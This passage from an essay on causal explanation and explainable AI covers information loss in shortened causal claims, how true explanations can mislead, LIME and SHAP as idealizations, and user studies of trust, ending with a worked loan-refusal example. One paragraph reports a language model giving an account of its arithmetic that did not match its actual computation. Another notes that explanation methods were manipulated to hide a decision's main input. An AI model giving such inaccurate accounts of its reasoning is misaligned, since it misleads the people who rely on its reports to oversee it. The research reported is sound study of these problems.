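Hearers also seem to interpret an explanation by asking what they would have said themselves. Participants who always cited the unusual cause in their own explanations drew much weaker conclusions about how the causes combined than participants whose choice depended on the combination. Interpreting explanations this way works well when the speaker and hearer choose causes similarly, but otherwise the hearer could easily go wrong.

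### What shortening loses

A speaker who shortens an explanation gives up some information to make it simpler. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*, propose a way to measure the loss. For each value c of a cause, they calculate how far setting the cause to c moves the chances of the outcomes y away from their overall level:

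D(c) = Σ p(y) × log₂[p(y) ÷ p(y | c)]

The information lost is the average D for the detailed description minus the average D for the shortened one.

Their experiments used imaginary things such as the Drol, a mushroom that often grows a bumpy stem in soil rich in minerals. Suppose 98% of Drol have bumpy stems in mineral-rich soil that is high in sodium, 70% in mineral-rich soil that is low in sodium, and only 1% in mineral-poor soil, whatever its sodium level. The two mineral-rich soils have D values of 2.27 and 0.23, which average 1.25. If we leave out sodium, they become a single mineral-rich soil with an 84% chance of bumpy stems and a D of 0.64. That is 0.61 lower than the average, but the change affects only two of the four soils, so the shorter claim loses about 0.31 bits.

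In the first experiment, 450 people read figures like these and rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary. When sodium made no difference, they rated the short claim, that mineral-rich soil causes bumpy stems, above both claims that mentioned sodium. The share of people who preferred the short claim to the claim about high-sodium soil fell as the short claim lost more information, from 36% with no loss to 21% with a loss of 0.03 bits and 10% with a loss of 0.31 bits.

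In the second experiment, 483 people rated the short claim before they saw the longer ones. Again, fewer people preferred the short claim when it lost more information. This was because they rated the high-sodium claim higher, while their ratings of the short claim hardly changed. People apparently don't rate a short claim lower for what it omits, even with the figures in front of them. Someone who hears only the short claim seems even less likely to notice that something is missing.

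Kinney and Lombrozo acknowledge another explanation, that people prefer claims about stronger causes. They also point out that extra detail can have unwanted implications. If someone tells you mineral-rich, high-sodium soil causes bumpy stems, you may assume low-sodium soil doesn't.

The experiments concerned conditions that combine, but we can also apply the formula to a causal chain. Whether a near cause is a good summary depends on what the hearer wants to predict. In the fleet of cars, the pump screens off the service, so shortening "the pump failed because the owner skipped the service" to "the pump failed" loses no information about overheating. But if the owner wants to know how long the new pump will last, the shorter version loses all the relevant information in the service record.

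Van Fraassen suggested that one explanation is better than another if it screens off the other but is not screened off by it. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, object that this would always require us to prefer the later cause in a chain. They cite evidence that people prefer earlier causes, though some of it is mixed. Hilton and colleagues found that people preferred the later cause when all the events were physical.

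### How a true explanation can mislead

Harding and colleagues judge an explanation by how much it helps the hearer. In their model, a literal hearer rules out only the situations in which the statement would be false. A speaker who knows the facts chooses the statement that would lead this literal hearer to the best decision, allowing for the effort of saying it. A more sophisticated hearer then asks in which situations the speaker would have chosen that statement. The explanation's goodness is how much it increases the reward this second hearer can expect.

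In one of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows his lateness is part of the reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that matters too. While Charlie is out of the room, Alice has time to name only one cause, and she says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew this, but he learns from her answer that the birthday didn't matter. If it had, Alice would have mentioned it instead, because that would have been more useful to him. He therefore apologises only for being late.

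Suppose Bob scores 1 for the right apology and −1 for the wrong one. Without Alice's explanation, he would have guessed and scored 0 on average. If Charlie was cross only about the lateness, Alice's explanation raises Bob's score to 1.

Now suppose Charlie was cross about both things, but Alice didn't know about the birthday. Her explanation is still true, since the lateness was one of the causes. But Bob reasons as before, makes the wrong apology and scores −1. He would have done better if she had said nothing. Harding and colleagues allow for explanations with negative goodness, although their examples assume the speaker knows all the facts and wants to help.

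An explanation that cites only the near cause can easily mislead, even when it is true, because the listener may draw a false conclusion from what it omits. Suppose a mechanic tells an owner, "The pump failed." That is true whether the pump failed because he skipped a service or because it had a manufacturing fault, while "You skipped the service" is true only in the first case. If he did skip the service, but expects her to mention neglect when she finds it, he will take her silence to mean that the pump was faulty, and he may skip the next service too.

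The omission does no harm if he already knows that skipping the service damaged the pump, or if he knows that this mechanic never comments on her customers' habits, because she would have said the same thing either way. Kirfel and colleagues' results make it plausible that people draw such conclusions from silence, but their experiments used causes that acted independently, so applying the results to earlier links in a chain is an extrapolation.

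A program that always reports the nearest cause will do so whatever happened earlier, so the omission of earlier causes from its message tells users nothing about whether those causes mattered. A user who reads the message as if a helpful person had written it may wrongly infer that no earlier cause was important.

### What an explanation of a model may leave out

Any readable explanation of a large AI model must leave out nearly all of its calculations. The philosopher Michael Strevens has proposed a rule for scientific explanations that could also apply here. As Sullivan (2024) describes it in *SIDEs*, we should keep the factors that make a difference to the outcome, and we may remove or even distort the rest. To test whether a factor makes a difference, we remove it and check whether the outcome still follows from what remains.

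Philosophers call a deliberately false assumption in an explanation an idealization. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature and treats molecules as if they did not interact. Molecules do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect this relation, and the false assumption makes that clear.

Strevens's test doesn't by itself favour near or far causes. If every link in the chain is certain, the overheating follows from either the skipped service or the failed pump alone, so we can leave out either one, but not both.

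The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not use black-box models, whose workings are too complicated to follow, for high-stakes decisions. One of her reasons is that explanations of such models must be wrong. If a simple explanation matched the model perfectly, we could use the explanation instead.

According to Sullivan, the philosopher Will Fleisher has defended these explanations as idealizations like the gas law. LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, explains a refused loan by making many slightly altered copies of the application, recording what the model decides about each, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the results. The model doesn't calculate that sum, but the sum is simple enough to understand, highlights the inputs that made a difference, and focuses on the pattern relevant to this decision. Falsehood alone is therefore not a good objection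 to LIME or to the gas law.

Sullivan replies that Fleisher has shown what such methods aim for, but not that they achieve it. In one comparison of explanation methods, the best agreed with the black-box model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers used LIME and SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, to produce explanations that hid the most important input. Because these methods can leave out the main reason for a decision, they can distort more than the details that make no difference to it.

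Idealizations can also mislead about blame. Sullivan gives the example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that pollution from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, but they let pollution from farms travel much further. Farms received too much of the blame, and the modellers later removed the assumption.

To distinguish useful idealizations from deceptive ones, Sullivan proposes asking four questions in order:

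1. What is the explanation for?
2. What kind of simplification does it use, and what justifies that kind for this purpose?
3. What rule must the simplification satisfy, and does it pass?
4. Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits?

An idealization fails if the answer to any of the questions is unsatisfactory or doesn't fit the other answers. One possible rule for the third question is that a simplified model must give the same output as the original for every input, but two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Another rule, suggested by Strevens's test, is that the original model must reach the same decision without the inputs the explanation treats as irrelevant. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had tested explanation methods this way.

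The first question matters because people want explanations for different purposes. A lender may want to tell an applicant how to get a loan next time. If the model rejected her mainly because of her race, she can't act on that, so the lender might advise her to pay off some debt. This advice could help her get a loan while still hiding the reason she was refused. Sullivan accepts this omission if the lender makes clear that it is giving advice, not explaining the decision. Good advice also has to account for effects outside the model, such as how changing jobs would affect both her income and her debts.

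The test involves "removing" an input, but it isn't obvious what that means, since the model has to receive some value. Marginal and conditional Shapley values, for example, use different replacement values. Sullivan's claim that explanation methods should follow Strevens's rule is also only a working hypothesis. A method that fails the test on its own might still be useful as one of several partial explanations, though giving people several can confuse them.

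### What people take from explanations of AI

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they need. They interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants usually understood what each explanation showed, but when a question went beyond the explanation, they often invented an answer from their own assumptions about how it worked. For example, one graph showed how an applicant's score would change if a single input changed, and participants used the shape of its curve to judge how important that input was. They filled a gap in their knowledge with a specific but unsupported answer, which differs from the illusion of explanatory depth, where people are unaware of the gap.

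More explanations, whether on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the participants' mistakes. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first points out what the current explanation can't establish and why, then gives one that answers the user's question. In an online study of 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The interviews were too few to show how common such mistakes are, but the larger study suggests that an explanation should come with a statement of its limits.

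Explanations can also increase trust without increasing understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, instead of judging the explanation's content. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least.

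But explanations can also help people judge whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged a language model's answers to problems and said how familiar each problem was. Those who couldn't solve a problem judged the answer much more accurately when they saw the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, along with the solution than when they saw the solution alone. People who already knew the answer could check the model's without an explanation. A short explanation may therefore be most useful to the people who are least able to notice what it omits.

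These studies measure different things, so their results are hard to combine. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier studies showing harm from clearly wrong explanations measured how accurately people and AI performed together. People could have performed worse because they trusted the AI differently, even if they understood it equally well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance (which includes accepting an AI's wrong answers) into two main groups. Some encourage people to examine the evidence themselves, and others help them understand the system and its reliability.

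Explanations can mislead people whether or not anyone intends it. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, therefore counts both cases as deception, and attributes the problem to technical limits, human biases and organisations' priorities as well as malice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues ran a user study to demonstrate that even explanations following recommended practice can deceive people. The advice to keep an explanation short and suited to its audience doesn't prevent this, because someone can use it to justify leaving out inconvenient facts.

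A language model's explanation of its own answer can also mislead, because the causes it cites may not have operated at all. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. It described the method taught in schools, adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. The attribution graph instead showed two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately. If so, a model may give natural-sounding explanations because it selects causes much as people do, even when those causes did not produce its answer.

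### Explaining a refused loan

A single loan decision can involve all of these problems. Suppose Maya pays £900 a month towards her debts. She recently lost a job that paid £3,000 a month and now earns £1,800 from part-time work, so her debt ratio, the share of her income that goes on debt payments, has risen from 30% to 50%. The lender's model rejects anyone with a ratio above 40%, and nothing else in her application counts against her. The model learned this limit from loans made during a recession. When the developers retrain it on recent loans, the limit rises to 55%.

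| Case | Debt ratio | Current model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's application | 50% | Refuses | Accepts |
| Maya had kept her job | 30% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Maya paid £200 a month less towards debts | 39% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Someone with Maya's debts who had always earned £1,800 | 50% | Refuses | Accepts |

The debt ratio is the near cause of the refusal, and the job loss is a far cause that acts through the ratio. The training data is further back in time but is on a separate branch of the causal history, because it set the model's limit and had nothing to do with Maya's job.

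Which of these causes to mention depends on who is asking. Harding and colleagues discuss a road death that a doctor attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. They argue that what matters is the decision each listener has to make, and not the speaker's profession. For Maya, an auditor and a developer, the lender might write:

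- **Applicant:** "The model refused your application because debt payments take 50% of your income and its limit is 40%; they took 30% before you lost your job."
- **Auditor:** "The model refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, whether their debts have grown or their income has fallen."
- **Developer:** "The model refuses people with debt ratios between 40% and 55% because we trained it on loans from a recession."

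We can test each sentence by asking whether it is faithful to the model, answers the reader's question, and would hold under small changes, and by asking what the reader might conclude from what it leaves out.

The first half of Maya's explanation is faithful, since lowering her ratio to 39% would change the decision. The second half describes her life rather than the model's calculation. Saying only that the model refused her because she lost her job would be misleading, since she might think the model had considered her employment. In fact, the model would also refuse someone who had always earned £1,800 and had the same debts.

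Maya probably wants to know what went wrong and what she can do about it. She could cut her payments to £720 a month or find a job that pays at least £2,250 a month. Her high ratio is a fairly stable reason for the refusal, because an error of £100 in her recorded income would not bring the ratio below the limit. The job loss is a more sensitive cause, because the model would still have accepted her after it if she had owed a little less.

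If the lender had mentioned only the ratio, the applicant might have concluded that she had borrowed too much, although her debts had not changed. The longer sentence prevents this mistake, but it leaves out the fact that the limit was based on recession loans, which she would need to know to challenge the decision.

The auditor could check that their sentence is faithful by submitting pairs of applications with the same debt ratio but different employment histories, and seeing whether the model ever treats them differently. The sentence describes the model's general behaviour, which Maya's case alone could not show. It holds across applicants but will stop being true when the developers retrain the model, so it should include the model version.

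The explanation could still mislead the auditor, who might assume that the rule affects everyone equally because the lender doesn't mention a difference. If women's incomes fall more often than men's after they have children, a model that uses a rule about debt and income may refuse more women, even though it never receives information about sex. The lender should therefore also report the refusal rates for each group.

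The developer's sentence is harder to verify because the recent loans may differ from the recession loans in other ways, such as their size or who applied for them. To find out whether the recession made the difference, the developer would have to retrain the model on loans that were otherwise similar. The sentence is useful to someone deciding whether to change the training data, but it doesn't explain why the current model refused Maya and accepted someone with a ratio of 35%, because both decisions came from the same training.

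It may not be stable for Maya either. If the developers retrained the model several times on different samples of recent loans and the limit varied between 48% and 62%, some versions would still refuse her. The sentence could also mislead a developer into thinking that 55% is the correct limit and 40% was a mistake. Loans from good years may make high debt ratios look safer than they are, and the lower limit could work better in the next recession.
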